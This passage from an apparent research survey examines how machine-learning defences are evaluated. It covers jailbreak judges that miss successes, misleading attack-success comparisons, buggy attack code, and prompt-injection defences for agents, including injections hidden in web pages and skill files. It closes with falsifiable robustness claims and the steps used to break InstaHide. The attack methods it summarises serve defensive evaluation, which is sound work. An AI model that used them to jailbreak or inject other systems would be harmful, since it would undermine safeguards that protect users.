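$$\alpha=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{FP}}{1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}}.$$

With FAR.AI's error rates, an observed success rate of 40% becomes $(0.40-0.023)/(1-0.023-0.236)$, or about 51%.

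This assumes that the judge errs as often on new answers as on the 600 labelled ones, but even among those its error rate varied by subject. It missed 11.4% of successful attacks in cybersecurity and 33.3% in biology, with no false positives in either. An observed attack success rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 45% in cybersecurity and 60% in biology. The biology figure is uncertain because the sample included only 60 successful biology attacks. Using the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, the corrected figure is between 52% and 74%. The final labels included no successful attacks on Claude or GPT models, so we can't use them to estimate how often the judge would miss successful attacks on those models.

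The published error rates may be somewhat too low. The researchers relabelled only the 84 answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, which reduced the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. They did not recheck the answers on which the two agreed, so the published rates leave out any mistakes that the judge and the human shared.

Missed successes matter more when a result has to reach a threshold. On the leaderboard, a jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. At the miss rate for biology, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average and usually wouldn't count. Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so some are still detected. But finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cybersecurity.

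A judge can also distort comparisons between systems, even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, the judge misses 24% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so it reports a 46% success rate. On the second, it misses 10% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so it reports 60%. They also describe a real case in which two judges often scored a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 as compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models.

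### Success rates that count different things

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2. The first, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, scored 89%. GCG, the automated string search, scored 31%. But the first method had 392 tries at each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a program picked the most promising answer for the judge. GCG had one try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

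When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The success rate over 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

They then sent a small Llama 2 model plain requests from another study, 50 times each, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge. A defence tested with one try per request can therefore look much stronger than an equally good one tested with hundreds.

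The choice of requests can instead make a defence look less robust than it is. The same set of supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong but gets a worse score.

### Tests that help the defence

A test can also give a defence information that it wouldn't have in real use. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured, in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, what share of a protected model's refusals came from its filter. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so testers can count the filter's blocks and the model's own refusals separately.

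The study placed the same text filter in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in each setting. The table shows which refusals came from the filter and which came from the models.

| What the filter reads | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
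| The request as the attacker disguised it, in code or formal logic | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the last row, the filter read the plain request, which can't happen in real use because a defender who could read it would already have defeated the disguise. The attack success rate was 1% in this setting, compared with 25% to 48% when the filter read what the attacker had sent. Testers can give the filter the plain request by accident, because some test programs store the plain and disguised requests side by side, and others have a single field that could hold either.

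The error mattered even more for ECSO, a defence that has a model check its answer about an image and, if necessary, write a new answer from a caption. When ECSO's internal steps received the plain request, it appeared to reduce attack success on one Gemini model by 63 percentage points. With the disguised request, the reduction was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the plain request would mainly help ECSO recognise harm, but in a follow-up on two open models it made no measurable difference to that step. Where the overall effect was large, at least half of it came from the step that writes the new answer. In that step, the model was answering a different request from the one the attacker had sent, so the result gave little information about the attack. Zhang and colleagues found the conditions for the same mistake in other test code, but no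 other published figure inflated by it.

A system with a filter that contributes little can still be safe if the model itself refuses harmful requests. But the developer may later put the same filter in front of a less cautious model. When 100 requests were sent as images, a text-only filter blocked none of them, and the model behind it refused 91. On a more compliant model, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with or without a text-only filter, and 2% of the time with a filter that could read images.

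### Bugs in the attack code

Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of images before they reach a classifier, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. In its reported results, the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the strongest earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the test code.

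The line of code applied BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient when a defence has no usable one. Sabre's noise filter already had a usable gradient, so the substitution only weakened the attack. Without the substitution, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 5% on MNIST. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 7 reduced MNIST accuracy to 0%.

The inventors released three more versions, and Carlini attacked each with another tiny change. Two of the versions rounded pixel values, which masked the gradients. When the attack ignored the rounding during its search, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% again. On MNIST, where one version turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, but earlier researchers had measured 13% against that kind of rounding alone. The last version became more accurate under the standard attack, so Carlini reversed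 the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%. The inventors said at different times that their original experiments included rounding and that they did not, so it is unclear what code produced the published figures.

The paper contained warning signs. On a set of speech recordings, it reported 84% accuracy without an attack and 96% under one. It also reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. The inventors replied that an attack triggers stronger noise filtering, which can improve accuracy. They also said that no attack method is guaranteed to find the grey picture, but a tester can make that picture without a search.

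### A fixed attack and a fixed judge

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer found that the standard test for another kind of privacy defence, against model inversion, uses a weak attack and an unreliable judge. In model inversion, an attacker with full access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in its training data. Researchers usually test defences with one published attack at its original settings, and a separate classifier judges whether each reconstructed face shows the right person.

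Smith and colleagues replaced the quantity that the attack minimises and made its steps ten times larger. The success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against another called Trap-MID. The 87.3% is higher than the standard attack achieved on an undefended model. They report the most successful attack's average for each model, so counting a face as leaked if any of the attacks recovered it would give figures at least as high.

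They then rescored the standard attack's reconstructions with a different judge, an adversarially trained classifier. The success rate fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for an undefended model, but rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for a model that was itself adversarially trained. The adversarially trained model therefore looked about half as leaky as the undefended one under the first judge and about twice as leaky under the second. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as correct. Correcting the scores would require reliable labels for a sample of the images, for example from people who compare the reconstructions with photographs of the real faces.

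## Which omissions recur and why

The table shows what the original claims and tests left out or got wrong in the cases so far. An asterisk marks a limit that at least one method's inventors had stated themselves. A dash means no case depended on that omission.

| Family of methods | Adaptation | Access | Budget | Goal | Timing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-classifier defences | Attacks fitted to the defence | – | Enough attack steps | – | – | Bugs in test code |
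| Certificates | – | Supplying the model | Changes beyond the radius* | Forcing the system to abstain* | – | – |
| Watermarks | Attacks that learn the rules | Querying the marked model | Rewording by hand* | Forgery | – | – |
| Image cloaks | Training on the public cloaking tool | Shrinking or cleaning the picture | – | – | Software released later | – |
| Concept erasure and unlearning | Searches tuned to the method | Retraining* | Longer retraining* | – | – | Wrong answers taken as forgetting |
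| Refusal training and filters | Attacks that learn from refusals | – | Repeated attempts | Forged data | – | Judges that miss successes |
| Privacy defences | Attacks tuned to the method | – | – | – | – | Averages over all records |

Adaptation is the only omission that appears in every family whose claims rested on tests. Certificates don't have this gap because a proof covers every attack within its set. But the pattern partly reflects how researchers found these cases. They usually re-examine a defence by designing an attack for it, so the fault they are most likely to find is a missing adaptive attack. Designers may overlook an attacker's goal just as often, but the table won't show that omission if their critics overlook the goal too.

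Budget and scoring problems appear in most families. Among these cases, only cloaks had problems with timing, and only certificates had problems with rounding errors, which fit none of the columns.

### How researchers chose their targets

Five well-known re-evaluations covered ten, nine, thirteen, eight and twelve defences, and nearly all of these turned out weaker than reported. The combined failure count, about 50 out of 52, means very little because the researchers chose their targets in different ways.

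Only Athalye and colleagues examined something close to a whole population, the nine papers at one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine (78%) failed at least partly. That rate is a fair description of the conference but a poor guide to failure rates elsewhere. Even if the nine had been a random draw from all defences of this kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 97%.

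The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated came from the first seven papers released on the subject, and early attempts may be weaker than later ones. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that leading conferences had accepted and that each illustrated a different idea. If they expected two defences to fail in the same situations, they kept only one. Nasr and colleagues likewise chose twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques.

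Zhan and colleagues call their eight defences a "representative and practical subset". They built their own versions on two small models and tested them on 100 of a benchmark's 1,054 cases. Two defences didn't suit the second model, so they tested those only on the first. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) also aimed for a representative variety in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, which covers image defences that adjust themselves while the classifier is running. None of these defences was significantly more robust than an ordinary defence, and some weakened the model they were protecting.

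The five samples also overlap. Zhan and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both tested Protect AI's filter and the defence of repeating the user's request after the outside material, so the total of 52 counts these twice. The studies also use different standards for failure. Zhan and colleagues stress that every attack success rate exceeded 50%, while Tramèr and colleagues set out to show only that each defence's accuracy was lower than reported. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote four of the five studies, so the record largely reflects which defences one circle of researchers chose to attack.

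Nobody knows how many attack results go unpublished. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to cover many defences at once. Some successful attacks on single defences are therefore probably never published. Unsuccessful attacks are even harder to publish. Missing reports of successful attacks make defences look better than they are, while missing reports of failed attacks have the opposite effect.

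### What a sound failure rate would need

To estimate soundly how often published defences fail, researchers would draw a random sample from a list of all of them. Attackers would then spend similar effort on each defence, apply one definition of failure and publish every result, including those for defences they couldn't break. A sample of about 100 defences would give the failure rate to within roughly 10 percentage points.

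*AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break image defences, shows how hard the early steps are. It started with 612,495 papers from a preprint server, which automatic filters reduced to 1,652 that might propose a defence. A manual search for clearly different defences with published code left 211 papers. Only 46 of these had code that could be made to run within a few hours. The usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions, which are little evidence of whether a defence works, though papers with usable code may still differ from the rest.

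The makers also count over thirty peer-reviewed image defences that later work showed to be ineffective. That is about 2% of the 1,652 papers on the longer list, though some of those don't propose a defence. Most published defences have no independent result either way.

Anyone calculating a failure rate would also have to decide whether to count papers or ideas. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training, which has held up fairly well. The benchmark includes only a few of these variants because an attack on one would probably work on the others. Counting papers would include them all and would probably give a lower failure rate than counting ideas.

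AI agents could make it practical to put equal effort into attacking each defence. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that its strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real-world defences in 2025, compared with 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Agents have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an agent trained to attack other models. On goals and environments it had not trained on, it found more working attacks than human testers did. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better than their automated search. An agent's failure to break a defence still wouldn't prove the defence robust, but the results would be comparable if the same agent attacked every defence in a random sample.

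### Defences that held

Some defences have also survived attacks designed for them, so the record doesn't show that every defence fails. Adversarial training kept nearly all of its reported robustness, and nobody has refuted the theorem behind LEACE.

In a newer example, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. The attacker was an AI agent that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Leaked secrets are unusually easy to check for because the developer knows exactly what the secret is, whereas nobody can write a similar check for all dangerous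 advice.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent's rules for agents on a small open model. The rules reduced the success rate of a fixed set of injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the fixed set, so it may have been weak. It was a single handwritten template, and the researchers say that a stronger, optimised attack remains untested.

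The record does support a narrower rule that when a defence has been tested only against attacks that weren't designed for it, the results are usually a poor guide to how it will do against one that was. Such results have proved unreliable for images, text and model weights, and for careful teams as well as careless ones. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### Why defenders stop too early

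The people who design a defence usually test it too. A critic can refute their claim with one working attack, so the designers have to show that no attack works. They must decide when to stop looking, and many stop after the standard attacks have failed.

Tramèr and colleagues found that teams often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and didn't adjust it to their own. They suspect that attack papers are partly to blame, because they typically present the successful attack but not how the researchers found it or what they tried first. Other teams ruled out a stronger attack without trying it. The PixelDefend paper, for example, dismissed attacks on the complete system because the gradients would vanish and the computation would be expensive. Athalye and colleagues got around both problems with an approximate gradient.

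A team can also fool itself by repairing its defence whenever an attack succeeds and publishing once the attacks stop working. The finished defence has then withstood only the attacks used to develop it. Athalye and colleagues liken running a final adaptive attack, after the last change to the defence, to evaluating a model on unseen test data.

This evidence shows what teams did but not why. Some may have wanted a good result, and others may have lacked experience in attacking models. Nasr and colleagues point out that the inventor of a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses, so self-testing isn't a mistake in itself.

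### Whether publication rewards low numbers

A common explanation is that journals and conferences prefer defences with very low attack success rates, which gives researchers a reason not to search too hard for attacks that break their own defences. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. None of the studies here tested it directly by comparing the attack success rates reported in accepted and rejected papers.

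The 2018 conference offers some evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. It accepted the paper on cascade adversarial training, which reported only 16% accuracy under a strong attack, and Mądry and colleagues' paper on adversarial training, which reported modest figures. But most of the other defences accepted that year reported better figures that turned out to be wrong.

Publishing only the defences that test well could inflate published results even if every researcher were honest and every reviewer fair. Suppose a hundred teams each test a different useless defence with an imperfect attack. Most of the attacks succeed, and those teams drop the idea. A few attacks happen to be poorly suited to the defence, so those teams get excellent results and write papers. The published defences would then be the ones with the most misleading tests.

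### The cost of a good attack

There is better evidence that testers use fixed benchmarks because these take little compute to run. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to produce one short string. That is 256,000 queries, while replaying an old attack takes one.

The history of the field also suggests that testers omit adaptive attacks because these take a lot of effort. Image researchers learned to run them between 2017 and 2020, when PGD gave them an easy and fairly reliable starting point. Language models had no equivalent, and testers went back to fixed lists of attacks, even though the earlier lessons were well known. Nasr and colleagues consider the adaptive testing of language-model defences worse than image researchers' practice a decade earlier. Effort can't be the whole explanation, though. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences,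 nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests, and found them weaker than reported.

The same thing may now be happening with defences that enforce rules outside the model, such as CaMeL and Progent. Narisetty and colleagues find that most of these defences' headline results come from fixed benchmarks, although the Progent paper also reports adaptive attacks on the part of the system that writes the rules.

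A fixed benchmark can also make a defence look stronger than it is because its attacks no longer work even without the defence. *False Floors* (2026) cites a set of handwritten attacks hidden in web pages, none of which succeeded in 140 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attacks hidden in skill files, which agents load to learn how to do a task, succeeded 50.5% of the time without a defence, with rates ranging from 26% to 94% depending on the model. A developer who tested a new filter only on the web pages would see no successful attacks even if the filter did nothing, and wouldn't learn whether it stops attacks in skill files. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt-injection defences, similarly finds that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

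### Problems that are hard to define

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the move from image classifiers to language models has made robustness research harder in three ways.

The problems are harder to define than misclassification, where a wrong label is easy to recognise. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Some successful attacks are also meaningless. For example, a model that repeats dangerous text the user pasted in gives the user no new information.

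These problems are also harder to solve. An attacker can follow a gradient through the pixels of an image, but text comes in separate words, so both attacks and defences involve much more trial and error. To test a safeguard meant to survive retraining, a tester has to search among the model's parameters, and there are often a thousand times as many of these as there are values in an input.

Finally, the results are harder to evaluate. If a defence uses a language model to block harmful answers and a tester uses the same model as the judge, the defence will score perfectly, because it has already removed every answer the judge would count as harmful. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

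Some researchers think jailbreaks should be an easier problem than attacks on image classifiers, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must label some pictures "cat" and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, so the developer still has to decide which answers to allow.

Their argument explains why errors in this field are hard to detect and why researchers disagree about what counts as progress, but not why the errors began. Image defences had a precise goal, a fixed limit on changes to the image and an objective score, and most of the re-examined ones still failed. Clear definitions helped mainly by letting critics prove these failures quickly.

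### Limits that readers dropped

People sometimes blame a method's inventors for claims they didn't make. RMU's inventors said that retraining would bring the knowledge back, and TAR's inventors excluded jailbreaks from their claims. The researchers who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, one of the nine methods from 2018, told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defence. Narisetty and colleagues describe how people misread benchmark scores in the same way, mistaking resistance to a known set of attacks for resistance to attackers.

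This is a fair defence of those inventors, and it is why the table has asterisks. It doesn't cover most of the image defences, which failed within their own threat models. Even for local intrinsic dimensionality it holds only in part, because the inventors also argued that the method was hard to evade and ran an adaptive attack to support this. A reader could reasonably have taken that as a robustness claim.

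### Partial defences

A filter that a skilled attacker can beat may still stop most attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and call filters a useful but limited part of a larger defence. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that most real attackers use simple tactics, even though researchers have published many powerful algorithms.

The argument holds as long as the defence does stop casual attackers, which also needs testing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) measured six defences that check or alter a user's message before the model answers. In 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, jailbreaks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. In the worst case, SmoothLLM raised the success rate on Phi-4, a small open model, from 24% to 38%. Some of the smaller increases may be due to chance, but a developer can't assume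 that a weak defence is better than none.

The benefit also shrinks as attackers make more attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. Some targets must therefore be much harder than others, and the model does protect those, but even an unsophisticated attacker can make ten attempts.

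Casual attackers can also copy skilled ones. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on most requests, using it takes no skill, so even a defence against beginners has to stop attacks devised by experts.

Companies can also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they distinguish average-case from worst-case progress and saw very little of the latter. The distinction matters more as models become more capable, because a single successful attack can then do more damage.

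### Unrealistic attackers

Critics of worst-case testing say that researchers assume attackers can do more than real ones can. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues checked this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) by asking 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. Research on poisoned training data often assumed that attackers could alter a larger share of the data than companies allow. Research on copying models and on fooling them from outside often assumed that attackers could make more queries than they could in practice.

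The same survey found that all six types of attack it covered were possible in practice. Since some attacks have versions that need fewer resources, Grosse and colleagues conclude that companies still need protection. The survey also provides little evidence about public chatbots, because the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and professional networks and turned away people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Anyone can send queries to a public chatbot, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to its parameters.

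Some of the attacks on language models relied on unrealistic help, such as a filter's confidence score after every attempt. But many successful attacks did not require a powerful attacker. Testers with no background in biosecurity used a chat window to get forbidden answers from a model that had been through unlearning, and cropping less than 1% of a picture defeated a watermark. Real attackers may use simple tactics mainly because those still work. If so, their present behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do against a defence that stopped those tactics.

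## What makes a robustness claim falsifiable

If nobody says beforehand which attacks a defence should stop, its inventors and critics can argue for years about whether an attack was realistic. The philosopher Karl Popper's test for scientific theories can catch robustness claims with this problem early. A theory passes only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would show it to be wrong.

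The test relies on an asymmetry in evidence. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a million white swans don't prove it. Popper contrasted Einstein's theory of relativity, which led to predictions that a measurement could have contradicted, with psychoanalysis, which Freud's followers could make fit whatever they observed.

Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, add that having to name an observation that would refute a claim forces people to be precise. Suppose someone says that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Every Scotsman who goes without sugar seems to support this, and the speaker can dismiss any who takes it as not a true Scotsman. A developer argues the same way if they answer every successful attack by saying that no real attacker would do that.

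A falsifiable claim can still be false. Linus Pauling's proposal that DNA has three strands was a proper scientific claim, but it was wrong. Falsifiability can also be hard to judge, because people may disagree about whether an observation contradicts a theory. Popper himself wrote that Darwinism was untestable and later took it back.

### Why precautions accumulate

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, applied Popper's test to computer security. Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will avoid harm, and $X$ the set of systems that use some protective measure. The argument then runs as follows:

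1. Security concerns the future. A successful attack shows that a system is not in $Y$, but no quiet period shows that it is, because the attack may come tomorrow.
2. "This measure is sufficient" means that everything in $X$ is also in $Y$. One system that uses the measure and still suffers an attack refutes it.
3. "This measure is necessary" means that everything in $Y$ is also in $X$. To refute it, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks the measure, and by step 1 nobody can observe that a system is secure.
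4. New evidence can therefore add a precaution to the list but can never remove one.

Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the advice that such passwords are unsafe, since a thief may guess it next year. Precautions that make sense individually can also be impossible to follow together. Someone who uses a different random password for each of 100 accounts, at a modest 40 bits each, has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising pi to 1,362 places.

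The weaker claim that a measure "improves security" is not much easier to falsify. If people who use the measure suffer as many attacks as people who don't, its supporters can reply that it is a backup that hasn't been needed yet, that the attack is too rare to show up in the data, or that attackers have found an easier way in for now. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and there is no difference, the claim is false.

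Researchers who test AI safeguards can follow this advice, because they can create the conditions themselves instead of waiting for criminals to do so. Alotaibi and Ahmed, for example, tested seven safeguards and found that five made no measurable difference. A developer could still insist that those five help against some other attack, but would then have to name that attack.

### How far the asymmetry goes

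Step 1 assumes a claim with no time limit, as Herley acknowledges. The asymmetry is real for such claims, but claimants can avoid it by adding a limit. For example, "Nobody can keep a six-letter password safe at this shop for ten years" is a claim of necessity, and fifteen years without incident would refute it. Similarly, a single classifier that survives 100 hours of expert attack without adversarial training would refute the claim that only adversarially trained classifiers can do so.

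A mathematical proof can establish that a system, as modeled, belongs to the secure set without anyone having to observe the future. Randomized smoothing, whose certificates hold for any classifier, would refute the claim that robustness to small $L_2$ changes requires adversarial training. But Herley and van Oorschot warn that only observation can show how well a real system matches the mathematical one that a proof covers. They describe an attack on SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, which researchers had proved secure. The proof's model left out differences in how real programs report errors, and attackers could use those differences to extract small pieces of the encrypted text.

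Böhme agrees that a proof can't guarantee a real system's security, but is more hopeful about narrowing the gap between proof and system through repeated counterexamples and repairs. He also points out that people may recognise a security property only after someone has violated it. In 2018 Google gave Android phones a tool for cropping pictures, and in 2023 researchers found that the cropped-out part was still in the file. A user who had cropped a credit card number out of a photograph could still have sent the number to a stranger. Someone writing a specification for the tool in 2018 could easily have forgotten to require that it delete the cropped-out part from the file.

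Repairing a robustness claim after a failure can improve it only if people state the repaired version before the next attack. Otherwise, they can redefine the claim to exclude each new counterexample, which is the "no true Scotsman" fallacy.

Critics of defences can make unfalsifiable claims too. Böhme argues that people must assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. This may be a sensible rule of caution, but by Herley's argument it is unfalsifiable as a factual claim, because nobody can observe that a system has no flaws. The common prediction that every AI defence will eventually be broken is unfalsifiable too. A critic could make it testable by predicting that a team with a stated budget will break a particular defence within a year.

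### The claim with its quantifiers

According to Herley, claims that a measure is sufficient are the ones that evidence can correct, and most robustness claims are of this kind. But a single successful attack refutes such a claim only if everyone agrees that the claim covered that attack. Carlini and colleagues warned that without a threat model, a claim is often either unfalsifiable or too easy to refute. The inventors of a defence could decide afterwards which attacks count and exclude every one that works, while critics could defeat any defence by altering the model's parameters or replacing the whole input image.

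A complete claim leaves neither side this choice. Let $D$ be the defence, $\mathcal{A}(T,B)$ the set of all attacks that threat model $T$ allows within budget $B$, and $M(a,D)$ the success rate of attack $a$ under measure $M$. The claim is

$$\text{for every } a\in\mathcal{A}(T,B):\quad M(a,D)\le p.$$

To refute it, a critic needs one attack in the set with a success rate above $p$. Tests with attacks $a_1,\dots,a_n$ establish something much weaker, even when the measured rates are exact:

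$$\max_{1\le i\le n} M(a_i,D)\le p.$$

The first statement implies the second if the set includes all the tested attacks, but the second doesn't imply the first. The 1.9% reported for Meta-SecAlign, for example, was only a statement of the second kind.

Anything left out of the first statement gives the claimant a way to avoid refutation:

- If the claim doesn't name a version of $D$, its makers can say that the attack worked only on an old one. Carlini had to attack four versions of Sabre.
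- If it doesn't specify $T$, they can say that the attacker had too much access, such as the queries used against the SelfHash watermark.
- A missing $B$ lets them say that the attack took too much effort. This is why it is unclear whether sending each question twice breaks antidistillation sampling.
- Without $M$, they can call a harmful answer too vague to count as a success.
- Without $p$, they can admit that the attack sometimes works and still call the defence strong. No particular success rate contradicts a phrase like "hard to circumvent", which the inventors of Erased Stable Diffusion used.

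A claim with every blank filled in can still be useless. If $p$ is 100%, no attack could refute the claim, and if $p$ is 90%, or the budget is one query, the claim may be true but too weak to reassure anyone. The claim gets stronger as $T$ and $B$ allow more attacks and as $p$ falls. An attack that refutes a weak version therefore also refutes every stronger one, but a developer who has to give up a strong version may still be able to defend a weaker one.

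### How cryptographers rank their assumptions

Cryptographers face a similar problem because they can rarely prove outright that a scheme is secure. Instead, they prove that it is secure if some mathematical problem is hard, and then have to decide whether to believe that the problem is hard. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, proposed ranking such assumptions by how easily a public challenge could show that they are false.

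The assumption that factoring is hard has the same form as the robustness claim above. Take a random number $N$ that is the product of two primes of $n$ bits each. For every algorithm $A$ that runs for at most time $t$,

$$\Pr\big[A(N)\text{ finds the two primes}\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The time $t$ corresponds to the budget and $\varepsilon$ to the threshold $p$. Factoring also makes a good challenge because anyone can publish a large number, and anyone can check a proposed solution by multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime.

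Naor's ranks depend mainly on how much work it takes to set the challenge and check a solution.

| Rank | Work for the person who sets and checks the challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | May grow with $1/\varepsilon$ | Breaking RSA encryption is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | May require running the attacker's program | A standard cipher such as AES is secure |
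| None of these | Nobody knows how to tell whether the attacker has won | Anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must "know" a secret exponent |

The difference between the first two ranks is large when $\varepsilon$ is small. For a chance of one in a billion, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 30, while $1/\varepsilon$ is a billion. An assumption's rank depends on the best challenge Naor could find for it, so a better challenge could move it up.

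A challenge must also give the attacker a fair chance of finding a rare weakness. If two in every billion numbers are easy to factor, the assumption is false for $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, but a single random number would almost never reveal this. Naor's solution is to publish a short code and accept the factors of any suitable number that a fixed formula maps to that code, so the solver can search many numbers for an easy one. A jailbreak contest with a few fixed questions may likewise miss a weakness that affects other questions.

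Naor's definitions don't cover AI systems, but the ranking loosely applies to them. A claim of robustness to small changes in images would rank near the top. The developer can publish the classifier and some test pictures, and a short program can check whether a submitted picture stays within the limit on changes and gets the wrong label. Mądry and colleagues did much the same. Claims about jailbreaks rank lower because an attacker needs to interact with the system and someone has to judge the answers.

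The claim that unlearning has removed a fact is relatively hard to falsify, because if the fact reappears after an attacker retrains the model, the method's inventors can say that the retraining taught it again. Deeb and Roger's test makes that reply much less plausible by retraining the model on some facts and evaluating it on others.

### InstaHide and its challenge

InstaHide is a method for training a model on private pictures, such as hospital scans, without revealing them to whoever runs the training. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, treat each picture as a list of numbers, mix it with several others, and flip the sign of each number at random:

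$$\tilde{x}=\sigma\circ(\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\dots+\lambda_kx_k)$$

Here $x_1$ is the private picture, $x_2$ to $x_k$ are the pictures mixed into it, the $\lambda$s are random weights that add up to 1, and $\sigma$ is a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s that the method never reuses. The result looks like coloured noise. A classifier trained on such mixtures of six pictures reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for ordinary training.

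Huang and colleagues supported the method's security by showing that four kinds of known attack mostly failed. They calculated that trying every combination of public pictures in a mixture of four would take about $10^{14}$ steps. They also argued that finding the right combination is hard for worst-case lists of numbers.

Carlini's main complaint in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (2020) is that the InstaHide paper made no refutable claims, because it promised privacy without defining it. A critic could only propose definitions and show that InstaHide failed each one, and its inventors could always hope that it met another. Carlini also objected that the paper's worst-case argument has the wrong quantifier. It shows that *some* collection of pictures would be hard to recover, but a hospital needs *its own* pictures to be hard to recover.

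The inventors did, however, issue a challenge that someone could win. According to the *InstaHide Challenge* (2020) page, it consisted of 5,000 encoded pictures, made by encoding each of 100 private pictures 50 times in mixtures of six. Under the paper's definition, an attack succeeds if it "substantially recovers a significant fraction of original images". This still leaves $p$ and $B$ vague, but it specifies what the attacker receives and has to produce.

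Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved it as follows:

1. They ignored the sign of every number. The flips are random, so the signs carry no information, and removing them leaves a picture that is much easier to work with.
2. They trained a neural network to recognise whether two encodings contain the same private picture.
3. They used it to sort the 5,000 encodings into groups, one for each private picture.
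4. For each private picture, they calculated the pixel values that best explained its whole group.

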